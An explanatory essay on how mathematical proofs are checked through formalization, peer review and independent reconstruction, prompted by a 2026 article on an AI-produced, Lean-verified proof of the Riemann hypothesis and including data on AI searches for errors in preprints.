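# How mathematicians verify proofs, and how AI disrupts it: the Popular Science article of December 2026

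## What does the article say, and what must a reader know first?

A mathematical proof is an argument that starts from accepted facts and shows why a statement must be true. Proofs can be long and people make mistakes, so other mathematicians read a proof, look for gaps, and ask questions before they come to rely on it. For most of the subject's history, people both wrote and checked the proofs. In 2026, AI systems solved a series of problems that had been open for decades, and some of the proofs came too fast or were far too long for human readers to check.

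*How do mathematicians verify a proof?* (Gibbons, 2026) discusses that change for a general audience. Courtney Gibbons, a mathematician, wrote it for The Conversation, a website where academics explain their subjects to the public, and the magazine Popular Science republished it on 3 December 2026. It is an explanatory article, not a research study, and takes about five minutes to read.

Gibbons is an associate professor of mathematics who joined the faculty of Hamilton College, in New York State, in July 2013, according to the college's page *Courtney R. Gibbons*. Her research is in commutative and homological algebra, fairly far from the number theory that opens her article. She has also spent a year on the staff of a US Senate committee, followed by a year as an AI policy fellow at the National Science Foundation. She has written for the public before, in a column of the American Mathematical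 Society, as Hamilton College reported. She therefore writes from experience about what mathematicians expect of one another, but as a well-informed outsider about the details of a proof about prime numbers.

### From conjecture to formal proof

A conjecture is a statement that somebody has proposed as true but nobody has yet proved. For example, someone who saw that 3 + 5 = 8, 7 + 9 = 16 and 11 + 21 = 32 might conjecture that two odd numbers always add up to an even number. Ten million examples would not prove this, because there are infinitely many pairs of odd numbers. The conjecture becomes a theorem once someone proves that it holds for every pair.

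Here is a proof in prose that the sum of two odd numbers is even. An odd number is one more than twice some whole number, so we can write the two numbers as 2a + 1 and 2b + 1. Their sum is 2a + 2b + 2, which equals 2(a + b + 1). This is twice a whole number, so it is even.

This is an informal proof, an argument written in ordinary mathematical prose for human readers, with the routine steps left out. It doesn't explain why one may reorder the terms of a sum or pull the 2 outside a bracket, because every reader knows. Research papers leave out much more. In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, De Toffoli and Duede say that the proofs mathematicians write are often incomplete, full of tacit assumptions, and dependent on what the community already knows, and that they fairly often contain small mistakes.

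*Can AI truly prove anything?* (Nesterov, 2026) gives the definition of a formal proof that the German mathematician David Hilbert arrived at about a century ago. A proof is a list of formal statements A₁, …, Aₙ, the last of which is the theorem. Each statement Aᵢ must either be an axiom, meaning a starting assumption fixed in advance, or follow from two earlier statements, Aⱼ and "Aⱼ implies Aᵢ". A program can check such a list because doing so takes no insight.

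For two odd numbers m and n, the formal version looks roughly like this:

1. m = 2a + 1 for some whole number a, by the definition of "odd".
2. n = 2b + 1 for some whole number b, by the same definition.
3. m + n = (2a + 1) + (2b + 1), from lines 1 and 2.
4. (2a + 1) + (2b + 1) = 2a + (1 + (2b + 1)), by the associative law of addition.
5. 1 + (2b + 1) = (2b + 1) + 1, by the commutative law of addition.
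6. (2b + 1) + 1 = 2b + (1 + 1), by the associative law again.
7. 2b + (1 + 1) = 2b + 2, because 1 + 1 = 2.
8. 2b + 2 = 2(b + 1), by the distributive law.
9. 2a + 2(b + 1) = 2(a + (b + 1)), by the distributive law again.
10. m + n = 2(a + (b + 1)), from lines 3 to 9.
11. m + n is even, by the definition of "even".

Even this is only an outline, because line 10 combines several substitutions and line 8 relies on the unstated fact that 2 = 2 × 1. A few short sentences of prose have become eleven lines, and a complete version would need more. This gives some idea of how long a proof that already fills hundreds of pages would become.

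Formalization means turning a statement and its informal proof into a formal statement and proof. Many mathematicians do this in Lean, a programming language and proof assistant. According to the magazine Asterisk, a proof assistant lets people express a proof in a format a computer can read, then verifies that the conclusions follow from the assumptions. Lean dates from 2013, according to the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026). Its logic differs in detail from Hilbert's, but in both, every step must follow a fixed rule. A user who typed line 8 as 2b + 2 = 2(b + 2) would get an error message.

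Most proofs never go through Lean. Mathematicians usually rely on peer review, in which a journal asks one or more referees, experts who are usually anonymous and unpaid, to judge a submitted paper. The best-known example is probably the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles worked on it for seven years in near isolation and presented a proof to applause in 1993, according to Live Science. An error turned up during peer review, and Wiles had to repair it.

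Many papers reach readers before any referee has seen them. These papers are called preprints, and authors usually post them on a public server called arXiv. If someone posted the odd-number proof above tonight, it would be a preprint, but its being online would not be evidence that it was right.

### The Riemann hypothesis

Prime numbers are the whole numbers above 1 that have no divisors except 1 and themselves: 2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and so on. They thin out as numbers grow, and the Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann put forward in 1859, concerns how evenly they do so. Riemann studied the zeta function, ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …, extended to complex numbers, which have a real and an imaginary part. The function equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and the other negative even numbers. The hypothesis is that all its remaining zeros have a real part of exactly ½. For primes, this would mean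 that a standard formula for how many there are up to a number x is never off by much more than the square root of x. For example, there are 78,498 primes up to one million, and the formula gives about 78,628. The error is about 130, while the square root of one million is 1,000.

The generalized Riemann hypothesis is the same claim for a wider family of functions that includes the zeta function. Among other things, it governs how evenly the primes are split among those ending in 1, 3, 7 and 9. Proving the general version would also prove the original, but not the other way round.

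### Gibbons's argument

Gibbons opens with Alessandro Masullo, a mathematician who had spent more than a decade trying to prove a generalization of the Riemann hypothesis. For months, Masullo and Brian Conrad, his former doctoral adviser, had been checking a proposed proof. They expected to need another year before making it public. This was their own estimate of the care such a prominent problem required, not a period set by any rule of the profession.

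On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced a proof he had produced with the company's model Claude. Gibbons writes that the announcement prompted the premature release of Masullo's manuscript. She adds that it came shortly after Anthropic's initial public offering and that Alpöge denies a commercial motive for the timing. She does not try to settle the motive, but says it was unusual not to wait longer, whatever the reason.

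She introduces Masullo's problem as a generalization and then writes that Alpöge had proved "the conjecture", so a reader could easily think that both had proved the same statement. Alpöge's result was the Riemann hypothesis itself, while Masullo was trying to prove the broader claim. The two also worked differently, since Masullo says he used no AI, according to Il Post's *C'è un altro matematico che potrebbe aver dimostrato l'ipotesi di Riemann* (2026).

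Gibbons then explains what mathematicians expect of a proof. They use proofs to show that something is true, she writes, but they also include exposition, a paper that walks the reader through what the authors did and why the result holds. "At a minimum, we expect the author to understand the argument," she writes. She contrasts this with Alpöge's proof, which consisted of millions of lines of computer code. The code worked when run, but a person would need years to understand what the AI did, why it worked and how it connects to existing mathematics.

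"Worked when run" means here that Lean accepted every step of the proof, whereas people usually run a program to get some output from it. Gibbons does not dispute that this proof passed, and there was little room to dispute it by the time her article reached Popular Science. On 22 November, the computer scientist Madhavapeddy (2026) had reported in *Was software just always too complex for humans?* that the proof had since been certified as correct, though no human yet understood how it worked.

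Gibbons argues that mathematicians expect a proof to come with an author who understands it and can explain it. Nobody, including the author, can yet explain millions of lines of machine-written code, so she objects that the code falls short of this expectation, even though it shows that the Riemann hypothesis is true. It is hard to dispute that nobody can explain the code, so her argument depends mainly on the claim about what mathematicians expect. People who share her unease disagree about how strong that claim should be. De Toffoli and Duede make understanding part of the definition, so that an argument no human can follow is not a proof at all, and they put the word "proof" in quotation marks. Gibbons writes "Alpöge's proof" without putting the word in quotation marks. On her weaker version, the code is a proof but lacks the exposition that normally comes with one.

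Her norm does not rule out computers. Thomas Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to pack equal spheres, relied on extensive computation, which caused some of the difficulties in its ordinary review. Hales responded with a project to verify the proof formally, which *Mathematics and the formal turn* (2023) counts as an early landmark. Hales knew what the computer was for and how its results fitted into the argument, which is the understanding Gibbons asks of an author.

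### Number, length and pace

AI could strain the checking of proofs in three ways. There may be too many proofs, single proofs may be too long, or announcements may come too fast. In Gibbons's opening, Alpöge's code is a problem of length and Masullo's early release is a problem of pace. The opening covers only two manuscripts, so it can't show whether there are too many proofs.

Complaints about the number of new proofs are common elsewhere. Yates (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician claims to have proven the Riemann hypothesis*, writes of a "flood of results", and the radio report *AI is shaking up the field of mathematics. But what comes next?* (Brumfiel, 2026) says AI-written proofs are giving mathematicians extra work. There is a plausible mechanism. The Oxford computer scientist Goldberg (2026), in *Mathematics and AI*, describes how, by September, a single prompt could ask a model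 to solve a problem, check its results, build a Lean certificate and write the paper. Goldberg notes that this works for some real problems and not for others. Where it works, producing another paper takes almost no effort, but reading it takes a referee as much effort as before. Showing that volume is the problem would still require data on how many AI-written proofs appear each month, how many arrive with a formal check, and how much refereeing time is available.

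Length needs other evidence, and the Riemann case is an extreme example. *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?* (Pagel, 2026) reports that Alpöge posted a four-page note together with 17 million lines of Lean. According to *AI is turning math into a science* (Cutts, 2026), the AI had also drafted 250,000 pages of prose, which Alpöge regarded as "slop" and thought it wrong to dump on colleagues. Gibbons's estimate of years looks safe, because someone who read one line of the code every second, eight hours a day, would need about 590 days to finish, and nobody follows a proof at that speed.

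Overlong proofs are older than AI, however. According to the magazine Plus, papers of several hundred pages are no longer uncommon, and there are not enough people to check them. Page counts can also be a misleading guide to how hard a proof is to check. Shinichi Mochizuki's claimed proof of the abc conjecture, from 2012, ran to more than 500 pages, but nearly all its readers failed to follow it because of its many new definitions, notation and theories (Quanta Magazine, *Why Mathematical Proof Is a Social Compact*, 2023). The useful measure is how long a competent reader needs to follow the argument, and whether anyone can shorten it or divide it among several people.

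The newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge describes July 2026 as a month in which old conjectures were settled one after another, with the results announced in tweets. An OpenAI model took an hour over the Cycle Double Cover Conjecture, a 50-year-old problem about networks, and on 20 July Alpöge tweeted that the 87-year-old Jacobian conjecture was false. The blog Proofs and Prompts, in a passage quoted by the Mastodon user theHigherGeometer (2026), points out that a machine can in principle generate and formally verify a proof in an arbitrarily short time, but human digestion, the work of explaining a result and finding its place, has natural limits. The evidence to look for on pace is the time between an announcement, its check and the first explanation that people can follow, along with authors' accounts of why they published when they did.

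Writers often treat these pressures as one, though they need different remedies. For example, Scientific American's *What happens when AI starts checking mathematicians’ work* presents computer checking as a help with the "accelerating pace and volume" of research, which it may well be as far as correctness goes. More referees would help with a backlog of ordinary papers but would help very little with 17 million lines of code. An agreement to delay announcements until someone could explain the result would have given Masullo and Conrad their year, but it would not have reduced the backlog.

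## How does a proof written by people come to be accepted?

Masullo and Conrad wanted another year for private checking, which is normally the first step. Mathematicians then usually give talks on the proof, post a preprint and submit the paper to a journal, where referees review it. If the result is useful, other mathematicians keep testing it for years. These readers look for different things, and few of them read every line.

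### From a draft to the textbooks

The first check is often a conversation. De Millo, Lipton and Perlis (1979), in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*, describe a mathematician with a new proof rushing out to find a listener, taking over a colleague's blackboard and telephoning friends in other cities. If nobody finds the idea believable, a wise author reconsiders. Otherwise the author writes it up and passes a draft around. A listener may notice in an afternoon that the method is too weak for the result, or think of a counterexample, but can't vouch for a calculation still in the author's notes. Reading the draft closely can take months, as it did for Masullo and Conrad.

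A seminar talk reaches more people but lasts only about an hour. *Checking correctness in mathematical peer review* (Greiffenhagen, 2023) cites research on seminars in which most of the audience followed the general line of a talk and had little interest in every detail of the proof. Listeners can miss a serious problem even over a whole lecture course. The mathematician Nick Katz sat through Wiles's course on the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem without noticing the gap that he later found as a referee.

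Next, the author usually posts a preprint, which anyone can read. Experts may go through a claimed solution to a famous problem within days, but an ordinary preprint may never be read carefully. Almost all the editors Greiffenhagen interviewed trusted published papers more than preprints, and some journals refuse papers that rely on results no journal has accepted yet.

The author also submits the paper to a journal. At leading journals, the editor often begins by asking a senior expert for a "quick opinion" on whether the result would be important if it were correct. *Judging Importance before Checking Correctness* (Greiffenhagen, 2023) reports that this takes the expert between a minute and half an hour. If the opinion is favorable, the editor looks for a referee to check the proof. The referee is often a younger mathematician with more time, and the senior expert may have suggested them.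 Editors at some journals put the chance of acceptance after a favorable quick opinion at 80 to 90 percent, while at other journals it is still below half.

Editors told Greiffenhagen that they had adopted quick opinions in the early 2000s because submissions were growing much faster than the supply of experts. Refereeing was therefore under strain well before AI systems could write proofs.

Most papers get a single referee, because a second would have to repeat a great deal of work. One editor thought that for some papers perhaps five people in the world could follow all the details. Greiffenhagen's interviewees typically spent eight to ten hours on a paper, compared with reported times of two to six hours in other disciplines. Fifty hours was not unusual, and one interviewee had once spent about six weeks doing nothing else. The author waits much longer than the refereeing itself takes,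 because the referee fits it around other duties. In mathematics, more than a year usually passes between a preprint and journal publication.

Referees report misprints and small slips, and very occasionally an error that invalidates the result. Far more often, they can't see how one line follows from the line before. The author then supplies the missing argument, which usually resolves the problem, although filling one gap sometimes creates another. An author who can't fill a gap may withdraw the paper. Some referees give up after two or three rounds.

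This exchange works only if the author can answer the referee. All of Greiffenhagen's interviewees held the author primarily responsible for correctness, and some disapproved of young mathematicians who use a journal to find out whether their own results are right. Gibbons expects, at a minimum, that the author understands the argument. Refereeing also requires this in practice, because a referee who is stuck on a step needs someone to ask.

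Most people who read a published paper want to use it. According to Greiffenhagen, mistakes typically surface when someone applies a result or tries to prove it another way, and the author is most often the one who finds them. If nobody uses a paper, its mistakes may remain indefinitely. One interviewee, reading the printer's proofs of a paper for the leading journal Inventiones Mathematicae, found a serious mistake that the referee had missed and withdrew the paper. The theorem was still true, and someone else proved it two years later. Another interviewee had a doctoral student whose calculations were correct but relied on a published paper that was wrong.

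Important theorems also acquire new proofs. De Millo and colleagues report that Carl Friedrich Gauss alone found at least half a dozen proofs of quadratic reciprocity, a theorem about the remainders that square numbers leave on division by primes, and that mathematicians knew more than fifty by 1979. With so many proofs, an error in one would hardly matter now. De Millo and colleagues also cite forcing, a technique that Paul Cohen used in set theory in 1964 and that hardly anyone understood at the time. Other people recast it in algebraic terms, connected it with familiar ideas and generalized it, and by 1979 graduate students were routinely learning it.

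### What referees check

In March 2009, Geist, Löwe and Van Kerkhove sent five questions to 27 journal editors, nine each from journals they judged to be of top, middle and lower rank (*Peer review and knowledge by testimony in mathematics*, 2010). Thirteen replied. Of the eleven who said how much a referee should check, six wanted the referee to check all the proofs in detail and five wanted only some checked. One of the six added that, to be reasonable, checking some would be enough.

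On average, the editors gave referees about 14 weeks for a 20-page paper. They expected the check for correctness to take from 5 to 80 hours, and several wouldn't name a figure because papers differ so much. They thought about 52 percent of referees checked correctness well. The average estimate was 61 percent among editors of top journals and 43 percent among those in the middle group.

Thirteen replies are too few for the percentages to mean much, and they record editors' impressions of referees. They do show that editors disagree about what a referee's approval should involve. Geist and colleagues point out that readers can't tell how a published paper was refereed, because referees are anonymous. They also quote the mathematician Melvyn Nathanson, who thinks that for most papers in most refereed journals, referees do little more than look at the introduction, the results and the general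 appearance of the proofs.

Greiffenhagen had much more material: 95 interviews (87 with editors and 8 with people who worked for publishers), 100 full referee reports and 120 quick opinions. Prestigious journals were overrepresented, so refereeing in general may be less careful than his interviewees described.

Many mathematicians said they do not read a proof line by line. They look first for the overall structure of the argument, then for where the difficult steps must be. One would open a 70-page paper on a well-known problem at page 37, because they had thought about the problem before and knew where the difficulty lay. Another read the first part of a 34-page paper carefully, found it excellent, and believed the second part. Referees slow down when a result seems too strong, a method seems too weak, or the level of detail suddenly drops.

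The philosopher Line Edslev Andersen interviewed seven mathematicians about refereeing and heard much the same. According to Greiffenhagen's summary, they typically didn't check every detail, compared the results with what they already knew, and took the author's reputation into account. The two studies support each other, but both rely mainly on what mathematicians say about refereeing. Giving referees papers with planted errors would better show how many they catch.

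Authors deliberately leave out some of the steps that referees skip. Geist and colleagues use the philosopher Don Fallis's distinction between two kinds of omission. In one, the author has checked the details and omits them for brevity, as in the odd-number proof, which doesn't mention the associative law. In the other, which Fallis calls an untraversed gap, the author has never directly verified the step, perhaps because everyone in the field takes it for granted. Readers can't tell from the text which kind an omission is. Andersen (2020), in *Acceptable gaps in mathematical proofs*, concludes from her interviews that refereeing limits how many intentional gaps of certain kinds are published. One plausible reason is that authors write out the hard steps because they expect an expert to check them.

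Referees usually know who wrote a paper, and they can use the author's reputation as another shortcut. One editor told Geist and colleagues that "almost nothing needs be checked" in some cases, such as when the author is well known. This saves scarce time, but Greiffenhagen's interviewees said they trust authors only in areas where those authors have a record. In 2022, the American Mathematical Society began hiding authors' names from referees at two of its journals to reduce bias.

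These habits work only as well as experts can guess where people go wrong, so they are bad at catching a mistake in a passage that everyone considers routine. A second referee with the same training might skip the same passage.

Geist and colleagues also measured how often referees agree with one another. Most mathematics journals use only one referee per paper, so they studied conferences instead, using a score on which 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. One mathematical conference scored 0.78, and seven conferences in theoretical computer science scored between 0.20 and 0.56. Two neuroscience journals and two information science conferences averaged 0.13. These scores are only weak evidence that proofs are easier to judge objectively than experiments, because only one conference was purely mathematical and the referees were recommending whether to accept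 a paper, which also depends on how interesting it is. Löwe has since concluded that agreement between referees in peer review data can't show whether mathematics has a special status.

### Does acceptance make a proof correct?

De Millo, Lipton and Perlis were computer scientists, and their real target was program verification, which uses a long chain of formal logic to show that software does what its specification requires. Supporters said it would give programs the certainty of mathematics. The three replied that mathematicians get their certainty from one another rather than from such chains of logic. A proof is a message to colleagues, who grow more confident in it as they retell it in their own terms, generalize it, use it and connect it with other subjects. Nobody retells the verification of a program, they argued, because it is long, shallow and unreadable, so people can only believe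 it blindly or not at all.

One of their examples concerns two groups of topologists, one American and one Japanese, who announced contradictory results about the same object. The groups exchanged proofs, and neither could find a mistake in the other's. Confidence shifted toward the American result when a third group produced another proof that agreed with it, and the Japanese group withdrew to reconsider, although nobody had found the error.

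The computer scientist Leslie Lamport objected in a letter to the journal that November. In *Comments on Social Processes and Proofs*, Lamport (1979) wrote that a theorem either can or cannot be derived from a set of axioms, and that he did not believe "a general election" should decide its correctness. The topologists' dispute supports his view, because at least one of the two proofs was wrong from the start. So does the history of the four-color theorem, the theorem that four colors are enough for any map if neighboring regions must differ. Alfred Kempe published a proof in 1879, and it stood for eleven years before Percy Heawood found a fatal flaw. The proof was invalid throughout those years, although the theorem itself was true, as a computer-assisted proof showed in 1976.

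But De Millo and colleagues had mostly written about whether mathematicians "feel confident about a theorem", which they said a social process determines. They also wrote that when mathematicians regard a theorem as established, they mean that someone could in principle derive it by formal logic. All of this is compatible with Lamport's view that the derivation exists or doesn't, whatever anybody thinks.

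More seriously, their account explains too little about when the confidence is deserved. Agreement among mathematicians is good evidence that a proof is correct only if enough of them have read it in ways that could have exposed a mistake. *The role of testimony in mathematics* (2020) starts from the fact that many mathematicians want several experts to have checked a proof before they rely on it without reading it. Experts with different backgrounds check a proof in different ways, so each one who finds nothing wrong makes a substantial error less likely. People who only repeat one expert's opinion add no further evidence. Andersen (2021), in *The Social Epistemology of Mathematical Proof*, likewise holds that the community accepts a purported proof only after a number of experts have checked it.

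Mathematicians need such testimony because they can't read everything they use. Geist and colleagues quote Thomas Hales on a fundamental theorem by Frederick Almgren, whose preprint ran to 1,728 pages. Hales wondered whether the reputations of the author and editors were enough to justify citing it, and thought he would be very fortunate to work through the proof in a year.

De Millo and colleagues were less successful in predicting that program verification was "bound to fail". Another letter writer in the same issue estimated that a computer of the time could check the 1,907 pages of *Principia Mathematica*, Alfred North Whitehead and Bertrand Russell's attempt to derive mathematics from logic, in under two hours. The writer thought that people should first understand a proof informally and then have a computer verify it, which is roughly how Hales later proceeded. Forty years later, people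 were still arguing about the paper by De Millo and colleagues. Lipton (2019), in *A Polemical Overreach?*, reported that Harry Lewis of Harvard was including it in a collection of 46 classic computer science papers, and that a colleague of Lewis had accused the paper of polemical overreach. The charge seems fair as regards computer checking, but the paper's description of how mathematicians come to trust one another's proofs agrees well with what Greiffenhagen's interviewees said decades later.

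### Four routes to a verdict

After Wiles announced his proof in June 1993, the editor Barry Mazur divided the manuscript of about 200 pages among six referees. Katz was assigned one of the chapters, and he and a colleague worked on it all summer, emailing Wiles questions almost daily. Wiles could usually answer quickly, but in August Katz asked a question that Wiles couldn't answer. The proof needed an upper limit on the size of an algebraic object called a Selmer group, and the method Wiles had adapted did not supply one.

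Wiles worked on the gap for about a year, in the later months with his former student Richard Taylor. In September 1994 he saw that an approach he had abandoned would get around it. The Annals of Mathematics published the new proof in May 1995, with a companion paper by Taylor and Wiles that supplied a missing step. Paul Wolfskehl had left a prize for a proof of the theorem, but its rules required two years to pass after publication, so Wiles collected it in 1997.

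This is refereeing at its best. Katz had to understand every step of his chapter, which he had not needed to do in the lecture course. But few papers get six referees, or even one who spends a summer on them.

Grigori Perelman proved the Poincaré conjecture, as part of a broader result, in three preprints totaling 68 pages that he posted between November 2002 and July 2003. The conjecture says, roughly, that if every loop in a finite three-dimensional space without an edge can shrink to a point, the space can be stretched into a sphere. Perelman gave talks in the United States in 2003 and answered questions, but he never submitted the papers to a journal.

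Perelman's preprints were very terse, so other people wrote out the details. Bruce Kleiner and John Lott posted notes as they went along, John Morgan and Gang Tian wrote a book, and Huai-Dong Cao and Xi-Ping Zhu wrote a long journal article. By mid-2006 all three teams had produced full accounts, each several times as long as the preprints. Kleiner and Lott found some incorrect statements and incomplete arguments, but all of them could be repaired using Perelman's own methods.

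Perelman's short papers took longer to check than many long ones because readers had to supply so much themselves. The teams' accounts were also better evidence than an ordinary referee's report, because the teams had to write every step in their own words and publish it. The Clay Mathematics Institute had offered a million dollars for a proof. As Greiffenhagen explains, its rules call for publication in a refereed journal, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians. The institute in effect accepted other people's published accounts in place of a journal article by Perelman. It awarded him the prize in 2010, and he declined it.

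Referees cannot always finish checking a proof, as the case of Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture shows. He announced it in 1998, with about 250 pages of text and three gigabytes of computer programs and data. The Annals of Mathematics appointed twelve referees, led by Gábor Fejes Tóth. After about four years, the panel reported that it was 99 percent certain the proof was correct, but that it couldn't certify all the computer calculations. An editor told Hales that the referees had no energy left and would not be able to certify the proof in the future either. The journal published the mathematical part in 2005.

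The 99 percent figure was an answer to one of the letter-writers of 1979, who had asked what probability anyone could possibly assign to a working proof. It expressed how confident a group of experts felt after years of finding no serious error. Nobody had calculated it, and it is hard to say what the other one percent referred to. Hales and his collaborators worked on their formal proof from 2003 to 2014, using proof assistants older than Lean.

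Shinichi Mochizuki's work on the abc conjecture passed refereeing but did not win general acceptance. The conjecture concerns whole numbers a, b and c that have no common factor and satisfy a + b = c. It says, roughly, that c is rarely much larger than the product of the different primes that divide the three numbers. In 2018, six years after Mochizuki posted his papers, the German number theorists Peter Scholze and Jakob Stix spent a week discussing them with him in Kyoto. They came away convinced that a step called Corollary 3.12 had a gap that no small change would fill. Mochizuki replied that they had misunderstood the theory.

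In 2021 a journal of Mochizuki's institute published the papers. He was its chief editor, although a separate committee handled the submission. According to Greiffenhagen, some mathematicians accept the proof, others think it is flawed, and many suspend judgment. The blog post *ABC is Still a Conjecture* is harsher, saying that Scholze and Stix had shown by 2018 that the argument was flawed and that belief in it seemed restricted to a small circle in Kyoto and Nottingham.

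The argument has continued, with Joshi (2025) taking a third position in *Final Report on the Mochizuki-Scholze-Stix Controversy*. He holds that Mochizuki's theory exists, but for a deeper reason than Mochizuki gave, and that the original papers rely on an earlier theorem that can't supply the many distinct structures they need. Mochizuki (2025), in *Report on the Current Situation Surrounding Inter-Universal Teichmüller Theory (IUT)*, again set out what he considers his critics' mathematical misunderstandings. Mochizuki (April 2026), in *On the Formalization of IUT*, described his group's first steps toward writing the theory in Lean, which he presents as a way to both communicate and verify it. His code for the passage that leads to the disputed corollary was a skeleton, not a formal proof, so it did not settle the disagreement.

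Acceptance seems to depend less on refereeing than on whether independent experts can reconstruct the argument. Mathematicians accept Perelman's proof, which never went through a journal, and three teams have reconstructed the argument from his 68 pages. Most specialists do not accept Mochizuki's proof, although it did go through a journal. After more than a decade, his critics still say that an essential step is missing.

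### How old is the process?

The headline of Gibbons's article calls the process "centuries-old", and a subheading describes mathematics as "inherently social and collaborative". Mathematicians have indeed scrutinized each other's proofs for centuries. On 1 March 1847, for example, Gabriel Lamé told the Paris Academy of Sciences that he had proved Fermat's Last Theorem. Joseph Liouville then questioned the proof's assumption that certain complex numbers, like whole numbers, split into prime factors in only one way. Within three months Liouville read out a letter from Ernst Kummer, who had already shown that the assumption fails, so Lamé's proof failed without ever going to a referee.

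Formal refereeing developed much more slowly. The Royal Society's *Philosophical Transactions* began in 1665, with Henry Oldenburg as its founding editor. Asimov Press' *A Defense of Peer Review* reproduces an 1832 referee report on a paper by Michael Faraday, and Greiffenhagen cites a study of reports on mathematical papers submitted to the Royal Society between 1832 and 1900. But according to Asimov Press, peer review became mainstream only in the 1950s, and *Nature* began requiring it in 1973 and *The Lancet* in 1976.

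Those last two dates come from a general science journal and a medical one, and mathematics journals may have followed a different timetable. Even so, journals seem to have made an outside referee's approval a normal condition of publication only in the twentieth century. Other parts of the routine are newer still, with the arXiv server opening in 1991 and quick opinions arriving in the early 2000s.

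## How many errors does human checking miss, and can AI find them?

Referees rarely check every line, so some papers with errors pass review. It is hard to say how many, because someone has to find the errors first. Until recently, that meant an expert reading each paper closely, but language models can now search hundreds of papers for errors.

### A search for counterexamples

Tim Gehrunger, a postdoctoral researcher at ETH Zurich, described one such search in *AI reviews are the new normal* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026). He and four colleagues ran it for MathArena, a project that tests AI on mathematics. They had OpenAI's model GPT-6.1 Sol extract the main theorems of arXiv papers and look for counterexamples, which are specific cases in which a theorem fails. Each counterexample was then verified and classified by severity.

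| Finding | 656 papers, January 2025 to July 2026 | 137 papers, August and September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| No counterexample | 35.7% | 60.6% |
| Edge case: a literal gap, but the intent is clear | 27.9% | 21.9% |
| Minor: an error with a simple repair | 30.5% | 16.1% |
| Major: a central claim needs reworking | 5.9% | 1.5% |

An edge-case error would be the claim that the product of two primes always has exactly four divisors. This is true of 15, whose divisors are 1, 3, 5 and 15, but 9 = 3 × 3 has only three. The author obviously meant two different primes, and the mistake would not mislead readers. So although nearly two-thirds of the earlier papers contained a literally false statement, only about one in seventeen had a major error.

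These rates are for preprints, some of which had probably not been refereed yet. The post describes the sample only as arXiv papers from those months, and it doesn't specify whether people or software verified the counterexamples. If some of the counterexamples were wrong, the 6 percent figure is too high. But the method also misses flawed proofs of true theorems, because a true theorem has no counterexamples. For example, it would have found nothing wrong with the main theorem of Kempe's 1879 paper on map coloring, which is true even though Kempe's proof was wrong.

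The rate fell from 6 percent to 1.5 percent, which is only two of 137 papers. At the earlier rate, there would have been about eight. The chance of seeing two or fewer would then be about 1 percent, so luck alone is unlikely to explain the drop.

Gehrunger thinks some authors had already run an AI check and fixed what it found. This matches what colleagues say in private. Another possibility is that more of the recent papers are partly AI-generated, and that errors in AI-generated arguments are harder for a model to find. More than a quarter of arXiv papers in those two months acknowledged using AI.

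Even if the first explanation is right, the drop is hard to interpret. Authors who check their drafts with a language model remove the errors that language models can find. A second search with a similar model will then find few errors, even if the kinds it can't detect are as common as before.

### What gets past referees

The figures for published papers are older and come from much smaller samples. *Some Data on the Frequency of Errors in Mathematics Papers* (Lamport, 2022) examines 84 reviews that the Berkeley algebraist George Bergman wrote for *Mathematical Reviews*. Bergman was one of the few reviewers there who read the papers carefully. Lamport judged that 28 of the 84 reviews, a third, reported a serious error. He defined this as an incorrect statement that the author had believed and could not easily correct. In 11 cases a stated result was wrong, not just its proof.

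One person's reviews in one field, ring theory, are weak evidence about mathematics as a whole. Lamport calls the data meager and says that deciding what counted as an error was subjective. Still, a careful reader kept finding serious errors in papers that had passed refereeing, and Lamport knew of no reason why other fields should be much different.

*Annals of Mathematics*, which published the proofs by Wiles and Hales, looks better, at least in its theorem statements. *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026) describes how a team wrote 50 theorem statements from the journal in Lean and then had AI models audit them. In seven of the 50 papers, the audit found a missing assumption without which the theorem was false. Most of the missing assumptions were trivial, like the word "different" in the example about primes. The audit did not cover the proofs.

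Joseph Grcar concluded in 2013 that corrections are rare in mathematics, although there is little reason to think that mathematicians make fewer errors than other researchers. The blog post *Errors in mathematics literature* (2013) quotes his suggestion that a culture of perfection discourages people from discussing mistakes. Lamport points out that Grcar's data show how often journals publish corrections, which is a poor guide to how often papers are wrong.

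Mathematicians reading the same argument can also disagree about whether it is valid. In *On mathematicians' different standards when evaluating elementary proofs*, Inglis, Mejia-Ramos and colleagues (2013) showed 109 research-active mathematicians a purported proof in undergraduate calculus. The participants disagreed substantially about its validity. Applied mathematicians were more likely than pure mathematicians to accept it, and those who rejected it were more confident than those who accepted it. Because the material was elementary, a lack of specialist knowledge is unlikely to explain the disagreement.

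But that experiment used only one argument, which may have been a borderline case. Weber and Czocher (2019), in *On mathematicians’ disagreements on what constitutes a proof*, asked 94 mathematicians about five arguments. The mathematicians disagreed about a visual argument and a computer-assisted one, which they regarded as atypical, but strongly agreed about proofs that used standard methods. Differing standards therefore probably explain few of the errors Bergman found. It seems more likely that nobody looked hard enough at the faulty steps.

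### When a lemma is wrong

Vladimir Voevodsky, who won the Fields Medal in 2002, found an error in one of his own papers about seven years after writing it. The paper, written in 1992–93, became part of the basis of motivic cohomology, a theory that attaches algebraic invariants to shapes defined by polynomial equations. Several groups studied the paper in seminars and built on it. Voevodsky (2014), in *Univalent Foundations*, recalled that he found the error only when he lectured on the material in 1999–2000, while Pierre Deligne took notes and checked every step. The proof of a key lemma was wrong, and the lemma could not be saved as stated.

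A lemma is a smaller result that an author proves on the way to a theorem. If the lemma is false, the proof of the theorem fails, but the theorem may still be true because a weaker lemma may be enough to prove it. For example, suppose an author uses the lemma that every positive number is larger than its square root. This is false, because the square root of ¼ is ½. But if the author only applies it to whole numbers above 1, a lemma about those numbers is enough. Voevodsky was able to replace his false lemma with a weaker and more complicated one that was enough for all the applications, and a corrected argument appeared in 2006.

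Some errors are much harder to repair. In 1986 Spencer Bloch published an influential paper in the same field, and Andrei Suslin soon found a mistake in the proof of its first lemma, which left almost all of the paper's claims without a proof. Bloch's new argument became public in 1993 and replaced one paragraph with 30 pages.

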